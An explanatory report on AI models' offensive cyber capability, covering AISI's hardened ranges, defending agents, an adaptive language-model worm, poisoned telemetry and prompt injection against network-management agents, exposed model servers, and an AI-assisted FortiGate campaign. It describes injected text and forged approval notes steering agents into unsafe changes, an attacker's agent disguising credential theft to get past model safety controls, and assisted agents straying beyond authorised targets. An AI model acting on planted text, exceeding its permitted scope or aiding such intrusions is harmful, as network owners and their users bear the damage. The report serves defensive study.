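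Reliability matters less to an attacker who can try again. An attack that succeeds 3 times in 10 has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and one that succeeds 6 times in 10 has a 99% chance. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone, which was true on The Last Ones because nobody was watching and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

The other range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs a physical process such as a factory line (the number of steps is from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

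AISI caps each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At list prices, an attempt of that length costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. An attacker could afford to aim a $1.19 attempt at almost any company, but the low price is only useful if some attempts succeed, and repeated attempts don't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

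### Zero Energy

The models that attacked The Last Ones found holes that had been left for them, which is an obvious objection to the test. AISI's next range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the designers used threat modelling, which means they worked out how an attacker would probably proceed and tried to block it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its architecture.

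The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has separate Windows account systems for the corporate offices, management and research, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each computer runs software that looks for malicious activity. The models started on an attack machine with a connection to the network but no login. The only guidance they received was their objective, which was to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research system's chief administrator. That password would give them control of the research system's Windows machines.

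GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run, though AISI notes that more time or different prompting might have helped it. Twelve runs are too few to show that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time.

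GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had spent five months building the range, so comparing the two times, as some news coverage did, doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

#### What the models found

On earlier ranges, models had mostly applied known techniques. The two Astra models instead formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, they drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before.

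This is good evidence of original discovery, but the range did have known vulnerabilities. Its machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, as Constantin reports. The network was therefore roughly two months behind on patches, which is better than many real companies manage. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up newly published flaws and had to rely on what they had learned in training or could work out during the test.

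The finding most relevant to network infrastructure was accidental. A configuration mistake in the range's router let a model forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services, including the servers that check everyone's logins, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Specialists had designed this network to resist attack, and they still missed the mistake. Forged addresses are an old weakness, and a version of it has long affected SNMP. The usual fix is a router rule that rejects outside traffic with an inside address.

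Because of that mistake, AISI treats the models as having started with a foothold inside the network, but without a login. Zero Energy is therefore much better evidence about lateral movement than about breaking in through a firewall. The next version of the range will test the two separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

#### How far the result carries

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so a criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account wouldn't get the same performance. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users and monitors their use of it. Such controls don't work on open-weight models. AISI found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between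 about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

Zero Energy's automated protections ran throughout the test, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or disconnect machines. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a real team would have had most of a day to notice the attack. Without a team present, the test can't show whether one would have noticed, which depends on how much noise the models' experiments made.

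Some other conditions also helped the models. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because it didn't work well in the simulation. That may have made passwords easier to steal. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no employees and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. A smaller network has less to search but also fewer ways in, and the easiest way in is often an employee who reuses a password. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness or a larger budget could improve on it.

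OpenAI gives both Astra models its top rating for cyber risk, "Critical". A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can either develop working zero-days in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. AISI's result supports the rating on the second criterion. It doesn't show that the models meet the first, which would require success against many real products.

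An attack can be novel in OpenAI's sense without belonging to a new attack class. Zero Energy still counts as acceleration, because a team of good human researchers with enough time could probably have run the same experiments and built the same tools.

### Putting a defender on the network

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, but Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker both with and without one. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, they first let an agent attack several networks unopposed, then put a second agent on some of those networks to stop it. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than the ones that beat Zero Energy.

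The agent used old methods. On a six-machine network named after the credit agency Equifax, it got in through a web software flaw with a 2017 CVE number. It then used login keys stored on the web servers to reach four databases, which still had their default passwords. On a 30-machine network, it tried to gain full control of the web servers through two known vulnerabilities and failed because both were patched. It then tried the default administrator password, which worked because nobody had changed it.

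In its one-hour session, the agent captured 20 of the 30 flags on that network, which are markers that prove an attacker reached a given place. Although passwords were weak everywhere, it missed the other ten because it overlooked a single connection and never found a way into the part of the network that held them.

Defending one machine made little difference. When a defending agent guarded a web server on the smaller network, the attacker got in through a second server with the same flaw. On the larger network, the attacker still took between 18 and 21 flags, depending on which machine had the defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in their summary that defending agents cut attacker success to between 0 and 55%, but that range leaves out these single-machine defences, against which the attacker took at least 60% of the flags.

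Two other arrangements stopped the attacker completely on both networks. In one, every machine had its own defending agent. In the other, a single agent had administrator access to all the machines. On the 30-machine network, with Opus 4.6 defending, the separate agents cost $63 and the central one $1.31. The central agent was in effect a management system. It cost so little because whoever controls such a system can change every machine in minutes, which is also why these systems attract intruders.

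The perfect scores look less impressive because the defenders on the 30-machine network set every machine's firewall to block traffic by default, which made all the servers unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured flags and compromised machines but did not score whether the servers could still do their work. In practice, a defender also has to keep services available to legitimate users. In one of the single-machine tests, the defending agent blocked traffic before adding any exceptions and locked itself out as well.

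They also tried two larger exercises that a commercial provider runs for military and corporate clients. In one, the attacker took all 16 machines when unopposed and none when an agent defended the network. In the other, a simulated technology company, the defender cut the number of lost machines by 45% and made the attacker three times slower. The defenders had considerable advantages, including a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. Real defenders should also have the map and passwords, though many companies lack an accurate map.

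On the technology company's network, a smaller model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. It still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence, because it didn't replace the stolen passwords and then locked itself out. The paper reports this failure fairly openly, even though several of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which the model is named after, and others work for the provider of the exercises.

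The same experiments also exposed a problem with testing agents on public ranges. In one run on Dante, a commercial practice network, the agent reached 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions online, so the researchers accepted only 14. An agent can therefore score well on a well-known range by finding or remembering solutions instead of working out the attacks itself. Zero Energy was new and had no internet connection, so its results are more convincing evidence of original work.

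### Live networks and human testers

Simulated networks are tidier than real ones, but a few studies have compared agents with people under more realistic conditions. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested both on a live university network of 8,000 machines. Penetration testing is authorised hacking to find weaknesses before criminals do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the study's system of cooperating agents, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten human participants.

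The ARTEMIS result is stronger evidence than any test on a range that agents can find real weaknesses, because nobody planted the university's weaknesses for the test. The network's size probably helped ARTEMIS too, since ten people can look closely at only a fraction of 8,000 machines, while agents can work on many at once. But ten people are a small sample, and authorised testers aim to find and report weaknesses, not to stay hidden for months as Salt Typhoon did. The result bears mainly on how well agents find ways in, and much less on whether they could keep their access while a security team tried to remove them.

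Most attackers will probably use agents as assistants, at least for a while. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much that helps in *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 testers and paired them by experience. In each pair, one tester chosen at random could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network in which only one outer section was reachable from outside.

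Testers who used a model found more valid weaknesses and reached more machines than those who worked without one, and more of them got into the internal networks. The best individual score, however, came from a tester without a model. Yu and colleagues also let the same model work alone for eight hours, and it didn't gain a foothold on any internal machine.

In Zero Energy, by contrast, models succeeded every time without help. Those Astra models were among the strongest available, and they effectively started inside. They also ran for longer, typically about twice as long for GPT-6.2 Astra and more than five times as long for GPT-6 Astra. Yu and colleagues describe just one unaided run, and they chose their model partly because it seldom refused security work, which a criminal would also want. Both results make sense if the best models can already work without a human partner and more accessible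 ones can't yet. If so, the cheap open models that the NCSC saw attackers using in November were probably more dangerous when a competent person directed them.

Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 human interventions by the 20 testers who had a model, or about one every eight and a half minutes per tester. Some interventions only approved what the model proposed. Others corrected or redirected it, and some of these led further into the network. An attacker who has to step in that often can't run hundreds of break-ins at once, so labour would still limit the number of victims much as it did before.

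Testers with a model also strayed outside the authorised targets far more often. Having a person in charge didn't prevent this, partly because the set of targets the model treated as permitted changed during the work. An agent that enters a supplier's network creates a legal problem for a company that hires testers, but this would matter little to a criminal.

Different testers using the same model tended to follow similar attack paths. This could help defenders, who might learn which paths a popular model tends to take and watch for them. It also means that many unrelated attackers could target the same weakness at about the same time.

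### Routers, firewalls and the software inside them

These experiments mostly measure control of ordinary computers. To win on Zero Energy, an agent had to control Windows machines, and in their larger exercises Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted the Linux or Windows machines under full control. The test networks include network equipment, but the results mostly don't measure attacks on it. Dante, for example, has a firewall among its 15 machines, but its flags are spread across the whole network, so the 14 that the agent captured are a poor measure of its skill against firewalls.

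Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyber attacks, runs FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite".

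GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results rose slightly with difficulty. Either the tiers don't match what is difficult for models, or each has too few challenges for differences of this size to mean much. The improvement between the two models is more informative because it appears in all three lower tiers. The blank in the top tier matters for OpenAI's "Critical" rating because it suggests that GPT-6 Astra still struggled with the hardest real products. Hardware is a broad category, so these percentages don't measure success rates against routers.

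How well the other results apply to routers depends on the weakness being exploited. Trying a default password on a router's login page is much like trying one on a server, which agents already do well. An agent that can use login keys found on a web server to get into a database should be able to use a password found on one router to get into the next, provided it recognises what it has found.

Finding a new flaw in a router's own software is a less certain step. Each manufacturer writes that software differently, and a researcher often needs the device itself, or a working imitation of it, to check that an attack succeeds. Zero Energy's models could test their ideas on the target for as long as needed, but an attacker who experiments on a company's only firewall risks causing an outage, which would bring an engineer to look at the device. Researchers could test the prediction that AI will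 make rare equipment worth attacking, but they would need to measure the cost of using an agent to produce a working exploit for an obscure router, including the cost of getting a router to practise on.

Agents might also make mistakes when reconfiguring a router they control. Two of the defending agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* locked themselves out of their own machines, even though they had administrators' passwords and a map of the network. An attacking agent could lose its connection in the same way by editing a firewall's rules or a router's routes, a mistake Salt Typhoon's operators had to avoid for years. The agent would have no one on the inside to restore its connection.

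Routing attacks are even harder to study on a test network. A false BGP announcement does its damage by spreading to other providers' routers, so a simulation of one company's network can show whether an agent can edit a route but not how the false route would spread. A realistic test would need to simulate many providers, only some of which check the origin of the routes they accept.

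## Experiments on attacks that depend on AI

The attacks on AISI's ranges counted as acceleration. Researchers have also tested attacks that may be impossible without AI: a worm that plans its own break-ins, false log entries that mislead an AI assistant running a network, and the takeover of AI servers left open to the internet. Three questions determine whether each attack is new: Does it exploit an old weakness? Could people have done the same without a model? Would it work against a victim that has no AI?

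### A worm that chooses its own way in

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Until recently, its author had to decide in advance how it would break into them. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and it couldn't use that flaw on machines with the patch installed.

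Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm that uses a language model to examine each machine, guess its weaknesses and write an attack to exploit them, rather than relying on a fixed method of entry. They used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices, and let it run unattended for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

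On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chains of infection were seven copies deep. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the network's 33. Guan and colleagues report 73.8% of the network, which matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines on which the worm had correctly identified the flaw.

The worm identified the right flaw in 82% of attempts, but its exploits succeeded only 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failed exploits, it had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. It compensated by trying again, often from a different infected machine. If every attempt had the same independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time. Some machines were evidently much harder to exploit than this assumes, because about ten of the 33 were still not under the worm's full control after a week.

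#### Why one patch doesn't stop it

Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness on every machine, drawing on the KEV catalogue and two other standard lists. The weaknesses were default passwords, exposed interfaces, configuration mistakes and known vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. Every infection therefore exploited a familiar kind of weakness that had a known fix.

Suppose a company has 30 machines and ten different flaws, each on three machines. If it patches the one flaw that WannaCry used, WannaCry can no longer infect any of them, but the adaptive worm can still attack the other 27.

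A worm dies out when each infected machine infects, on average, fewer than one other. If an infected machine would infect four others on a fully vulnerable network, the owner has to secure more than three quarters of the machines against every weakness the worm can exploit. One patch can achieve that against a fixed worm, but an adaptive worm requires good upkeep across most of the network. Splitting the network into sections also helps, because an infected machine can then reach fewer others. In the experiment, every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge is the worst case.

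The experiment also included three extra machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, it needed only a single document containing public exploit instructions. The worm was therefore following published work and discovered nothing itself. Owners who take weeks to patch are still at risk, because a worm that can read new advisories doesn't have to wait for its author to release an update.

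#### What the experiment left out

The test network had no security software and nobody monitoring it, and every machine had a flaw. On a better-maintained network, the worm would have to search for the few vulnerable machines, and each failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice it. But Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

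The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. By comparison, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. A reasonably attentive security team could respond within five days, although faster chips and better models will shorten the time such a worm needs to spread.

The worm's biggest practical constraint is that it needs a GPU to run its model. Five of the 33 machines stood in for computers with GPUs, but during the main runs the model ran on a pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. Those runs therefore didn't test whether the worm could set up its own model on a machine it had compromised. In a separate test with real GPUs, it did this in 22 of 32 attempts. Using the pool may also have made the worm spread faster than it would for an attacker starting with one GPU.

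A router has far too little computing power to run such a model. So did the small devices in the experiment, so the copies of the worm on them sent their queries to a machine with a GPU. An infected router could presumably do the same. On a network without a suitable GPU, the worm would need to connect to one outside. A firewall could block that connection, and a router that suddenly starts a long exchange with an unfamiliar server should look odd to anyone who checks.

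Guan and colleagues point out that a worm running on stolen GPUs costs its operator nothing per infection. In the dental-practice example, the cost of each attempt ruled out targets worth less than $400. With free computing, that minimum disappears, although the operator still risks arrest and has to turn infections into money. There is also no AI company that could refuse the requests or close the account.

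#### Whether the worm is new

A competent team could have broken into any of these machines, and the worm's victims don't need to use AI. This suggests that AI sped up the individual break-ins rather than made them possible.

The worm as a whole has a better claim to be new. Human intruders can adapt to each machine but have to stay connected and make the decisions, while older worms ran unattended but couldn't adapt. Guan and colleagues built a worm that adapts without an operator, which would be impossible without a model. It therefore fits the definition of a new attack class, even though it is made entirely of old attacks. The main runs don't provide the clearest proof, which would be a worm adapting inside a network with no outside connection, where no operator could have helped it. In those runs, the worm's reasoning came from a model on the researchers' own GPUs.

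### False evidence for an AI operations assistant

Some organisations now use AI assistants to read their telemetry (the logs, measurements and alerts their systems produce) and diagnose faults. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) gives the example of Cisco, which offers administrators such a tool as a chat interface. Some of these tools only suggest repairs, while others carry them out.

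AI assistants that manage computer systems read some data that comes from outsiders. When a visitor asks a website for a page that doesn't exist, for example, the server typically records the requested address, whatever it contains. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* how an attacker can exploit this. They sent requests that left misleading telemetry, and the assistant acted on it in ways that compromised the system it was managing. False data can, for instance, lead an assistant to replace software with an older version that has a known vulnerability. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the assistant makes the change with its own.

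The planted text can mislead the assistant just by giving a plausible but wrong explanation of a fault, since the assistant's job is to find explanations and act on them. A filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would miss this text because it doesn't have to look like an order.

Pasquini and colleagues proposed cleaning the telemetry before the model reads it. Logs have a predictable structure, so a program can identify and remove the parts an outsider could have written. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this blocked the attacks without hurting the assistants' normal performance. The result is encouraging, but the method relies on most faults being diagnosable without the removed text.

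Security monitoring is harder to protect this way because the assistant often has to examine text that an intruder supplied, such as a username they tried or a strange web address they requested. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested attacks hidden in such text. Direct commands to override the model's instructions didn't work. Text that gave the model a different role to play was the most effective way to make it misjudge whether an event was malicious. Summaries were much easier to corrupt than either those judgements or the model's recommended fixes. This is a problem when a person is relied on to check the assistant's work, since that person may see only the summary.

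#### Tests on agents that manage networks

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem directly on network management. In each scenario, an agent receives a legitimate task, such as investigating packet loss, along with a ticket, log or chat message. It then chooses one action, such as fetching more logs, opening a ticket or changing a device's configuration. In the 80 attack scenarios, the ticket, log or message contains planted text. In half of them the text is a crude order to ignore policy, and in the rest it is more believable, such as a note that a manager has already approved the change.

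The experiment ran every attack scenario on three models, for 240 attempts in total. With no defence, 198 of them (82.5%) ended in an unsafe action. Safety instructions in the prompt cut this to about a quarter, and marking the outside text as untrusted cut it to 18%. A second check by a model that could not see the planted text brought it down to 10%. Banning all configuration changes left 5%, but it also blocked every legitimate change, which would make the agent useless for much of the job.

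The best defence was a check by ordinary software outside the model. Before any high-impact change, the software looked up the official approval record and checked that it matched the device, the exact change and the maintenance window. It blocked all 240 attacks and allowed every properly approved change.

The design almost guarantees the zero result, because the checkpoint never accepts a forged note as proof of approval, however persuasive, and the test assumed that attackers couldn't alter the official record. The more useful finding is that the checkpoint hardly interfered with legitimate work. A real intruder might be able to alter the record, though. Salt Typhoon's operators broke into administrators' accounts, and someone with the right account could approve the change.

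The 82.5% figure is a poor guide to how often current products would fail. All three models were small and old, with seven or eight billion parameters, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But each scenario involved only one decision. An agent that works on a fault for hours reads far more text, including the results of its own earlier actions, which gives an attacker more chances to mislead it.

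A checkpoint of this kind also slows repairs. A company that wants an assistant to repair faults at three in the morning won't want it to wait for a manager, so it will probably approve some routine repairs in advance. Attackers would then try to trigger the repairs on that list. Reinstalling an earlier version of faulty software, the harmful repair in the telemetry attack, is the kind of repair a company might approve in advance.

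#### An old trick with a new victim

This attack works only if the network has an AI assistant, which makes it the clearest case of a new class. The main objection to calling the class new is that such deception predates AI. A forged ticket can fool a tired engineer, and simpler automation can be deceived too. If a firewall automatically blocks any address that sends suspicious traffic, an attacker can forge a customer's address to get that customer blocked.

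The objection is partly right, but an attacker who tricks an assistant with broad permissions can make it do anything those permissions allow, whereas a fixed rule can only do the one thing it was written to do. The assistant also reads log entries that no engineer would look at, and planted text that works on one assistant may well work on others built on the same model.

Much of the remedy is already long-standing practice among network operators, who restrict what each account may change and require approval for risky changes. They can apply both rules to an AI assistant, but they would have to avoid giving it a full administrator's account just because that is easier to set up. So far, the evidence for these attacks comes from researchers' test systems. It shows that the attacks can work, but not how often criminals try them.

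### AI servers left open to the internet

Organisations that run their own models host them on a server, and larger organisations often add a gateway, which passes requests to several models and stores the keys to the paid ones. On many of these servers, the interface that accepts questions also lets the user download, replace or delete models, which makes it a management interface. Many of these interfaces have no password.

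Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, blame this partly on the software's designers, who rely on the owner to provide a trusted network. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default. But its documented setup for several users opens it to the whole network, and to the internet if no firewall blocks access. *InferD* cites a survey that found 320,102 publicly reachable AI services, many without authentication.

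Counts of exposed servers vary widely even for Ollama alone. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives nearly 20,000 from a search engine that indexes internet-connected devices, and 152,137 from researchers who watched for 362 days. The second figure is a running total that includes servers exposed only briefly, so the first is probably the better estimate of how many an attacker could find on a given day.

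#### What visitors do

Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days, up to 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were for the server's list of models or its software version. Many of the rest were trivial questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, presumably sent to check that the server had a working model.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports a similar pattern from 14 decoys that Lenhard's company, Vectoral, launched in late October. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Roughly three quarters of the requests only checked what was available.

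Only about 6% of the addresses in Lenhard's data asked a model for generated text, compared with at least 36% in the data from Elzer and colleagues. Lenhard's decoys imitated three products instead of one, which may explain some of the difference. Vectoral, which published the lower figure, sells fraud detection, so its commercial interest would more likely have led it to overstate the threat than to understate it.

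Not all of this traffic is hostile. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran their own decoys for eight weeks and found that 71% of addresses sent only one request. Many belonged to well-known scanning services. The number of requests is therefore a bad measure of how many people are attacking AI servers.

The requests that went further suggest several motives. Some were attempts to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Others were instructions for the decoys to download models altered so that they wouldn't refuse harmful requests. Elzer and colleagues also found 172 prompts telling the model to pose as a more capable one, which would make sense if someone was reselling access and cheating the customers. One attacker tried to change a model's instructions so that it would ask users for a bitcoin donation.

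Credential theft is more serious for the rest of the network. Hammouchi and Lenzini's imitation gateway received 601 requests from three addresses that carried a program for collecting passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts. The program was designed to return what it found inside the gateway's normal reply, so a defender watching only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed it. A version with more features appeared three days after the first, so somebody was improving it.

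Gateways are attractive targets because, like router management systems, they hold credentials for many other services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes real attacks on exposed AI systems, which Microsoft investigated. The intruders exploited the same gateway product, LiteLLM, then stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

#### Borrowed models that run attacks

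Some people who connect to exposed model servers try to use them to attack others. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes how, in March 2026, somebody connected a decoy model server to HexStrike AI, a collection of more than 150 hacking tools that an AI agent can operate. In another case, Zenity Labs saw an attempt to attack a real target, and repeated retry commands suggested that a person was directing it. In June, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed models as the reasoning component of an automated hacking tool.

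*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that Symantec researchers reported in October 2026. Its operators designed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It was meant to search for exposed models and use them to plan attacks on separate victims, where it would steal credentials and install mining software. Its instructions included about 74 tools and disguised credential theft as ordinary software development to get past the safety controls of commercial models.

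Symantec captured these instructions during the summer, when the agent tried to use one of the company's decoys. The decoy didn't run the attacker's tools, so the figure of 100,000 actions is a design limit rather than a count of what the agent did, and the agent might have failed long before reaching it. An agent that relies on whatever models it finds will often end up with weak ones, and the testers' cheap open model in *Beyond Automation* achieved little when it worked alone. However, Guan and colleagues achieved a lot with a small model and a good harness.

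The attacker benefits mainly by saving money and staying hidden, because the server's owner pays for the computing and an AI company that investigates the requests will find the owner's account instead of the attacker's. Criminals were already trying a cruder version of the attack Guan and colleagues had tested, which uses stolen computing power to run its AI. A worm that used exposed servers wouldn't need to find a GPU inside each victim's network, but it would need an internet connection and would lose access to its AI whenever owners closed the servers it was using.

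#### How much of this is new

Symantec's researchers said that none of the agent's techniques was new. On this view, AI servers are just the latest product that people have connected carelessly. An exposed interface without a password is an old weakness, and the fixes that work for routers also work for AI servers. Criminals were stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency long before model servers existed.

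Taking over a model server is arguably a new kind of theft because the thief gets a system that can reason and plan the next attack, unlike an ordinary server. If the model also has tools and permissions, the thief may be able to direct it against its owner. Sekoia, a security company, saw an intruder attempt this on a decoy server for building AI agents. The intruder stole the stored credentials and then tried to misuse the agent itself.

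The definition of a new attack class is more useful if it covers only attacks that depend on the target being an AI. Taken literally, it would include every attack on an AI server, because none could exist without the server, and by the same logic every new product would create a new class. Tricking an agent into misusing its own permissions depends on the target being an AI, while installing mining software on a model server or stealing its keys does not. Most of what the decoys recorded therefore doesn't belong to a new class, because it resulted from the familiar mistake of leaving a server exposed.

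### Old flaws behind an agent

Companies are also placing agents in front of existing services, so that customers can make requests in ordinary language instead of using the website. An agent might make such a service safer, because it can refuse suspicious requests. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Agent in the Middle*, using 44 documented vulnerabilities in twelve families of web applications. They built agent interfaces on top of the vulnerable software, without letting the designers see the flaws, and then had a malicious user ask the agent to carry out each attack.

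In the main configuration, 40 of the 44 vulnerabilities (91%) were still exploitable. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of several attempts. The agent didn't prevent any attack that the interface allowed, and in one case it helped by filling in steps the attacker had left out.

The design of the interface affected how many flaws remained exploitable far more than the choice of agent did. The share of exploitable flaws ranged from 39% to 95% across the designs tested, while switching between three commercial agents changed it by at most 4.5 percentage points, or two of the 44 flaws. The safer designs left out operations or restricted what the user could enter. Some also stopped customers from doing legitimate things.

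These attacks aren't new, since all 44 also worked through the original website. Yang and colleagues didn't test routers, but a chat assistant for managing routers would similarly sit on top of existing management software. Their findings therefore suggest that a manufacturer shouldn't rely on the assistant to keep attackers from exploiting a flaw in that software. Giving the assistant only the operations an administrator needs would probably help more, but the manufacturer would still have to fix the flaw.

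## The FortiGate campaign of early 2026

Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls often also serve as an organisation's VPN gateway. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker who apparently wanted money got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes someone of low to medium skill who relied on commercial language models throughout. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker got in through exposed management interfaces that were protected only by weak passwords.

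### Files on an open server

AWS found the attacker's publicly accessible server during routine monitoring. It held source code, victims' configuration files and attack plans written by a language model. According to the security news site CyberInsider, an independent researcher also examined an exposed server, which held more than 1,400 files from what appears to be the same campaign.

Investigators usually see only what reached the victim's network, where a program written by a model looks much like any other. Here they could also read the attacker's plans and some of the prompts, so the evidence about methods is unusually good. The evidence about results is weaker, because some of the plans may never have been carried out. The files also can't show how many hours a person spent at the keyboard. The two investigations may have drawn on the same files, so they can't be treated as fully independent.

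This kind of evidence also comes only from careless attackers. An attacker who left stolen passwords on an open server may not show what a competent criminal can do with the same models.

### From the login page to the backups

The attacker searched the internet for FortiGate login pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them, which is essentially what Mirai did to cameras and home routers. AI helped write the scripts that ran the search but added little to the password guessing.

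Once logged in, the attacker downloaded the firewall's configuration, including VPN users' passwords in a recoverable form. Scripts written with AI help then decrypted and sorted the stolen files. At an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region, the attacker had only a read-only account, which was enough to copy everything. CyberInsider reports that two scripts probably decrypted the passwords through a Fortinet weakness with a 2019 CVE number, and that some of those passwords also worked on the company's internal accounts. A known flaw therefore probably played a part, but only after the attacker had logged in. Changing only the administrator's password after such a theft leaves the other stolen passwords working.

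A stolen VPN password let the attacker connect to the internal network as an employee would. A custom program then sorted the networks it found by size, looked for the servers that check Windows logins and ranked the weaknesses. AWS concluded that AI had helped write this program, because its comments merely repeated the names of functions and more work had gone into formatting the output than into making the program reliable. That conclusion is fairly safe because AI-written plans were found with the program, although beginners write code like that too. At several organisations, the attacker copied the entire database of scrambled Windows passwords. In at least one, the chief administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored in the firewall.

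AI made its most distinctive contribution when the attacker got stuck inside a network. In one case the attacker gave a model the victim's full internal layout, including machine names and working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems. A script can't produce such a plan, so before language models an intruder in this position needed a more experienced colleague.

The attacker's last targets were backup servers. These servers store passwords for accounts with broad access, and a company that has lost its backups is much more likely to pay a ransom. AWS thinks the attacker was probably preparing to deploy ransomware, but it doesn't describe any victim whose files the attacker encrypted.

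### An assistant or an agent

Later accounts describe a more automated operation than the word "assistant" suggests. The attacker had built a program called CHECKER2, which took stolen firewall configurations in batches, tried to connect through each VPN and mapped the network behind it. One set of logs covers 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Assured (2026), a security magazine, calls these "potential targets", so the figure can't be added to the 600 firewalls or used in place of that count. It may be higher because the attacker had configurations from other sources, or because AWS counted only the break-ins it could confirm.

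CHECKER2 was a script that followed fixed steps. It passed its results to a second program, ARXON, which sent them to commercial models, including Claude and DeepSeek, and received priorities and attack plans. At this stage the models were still used only for advice.

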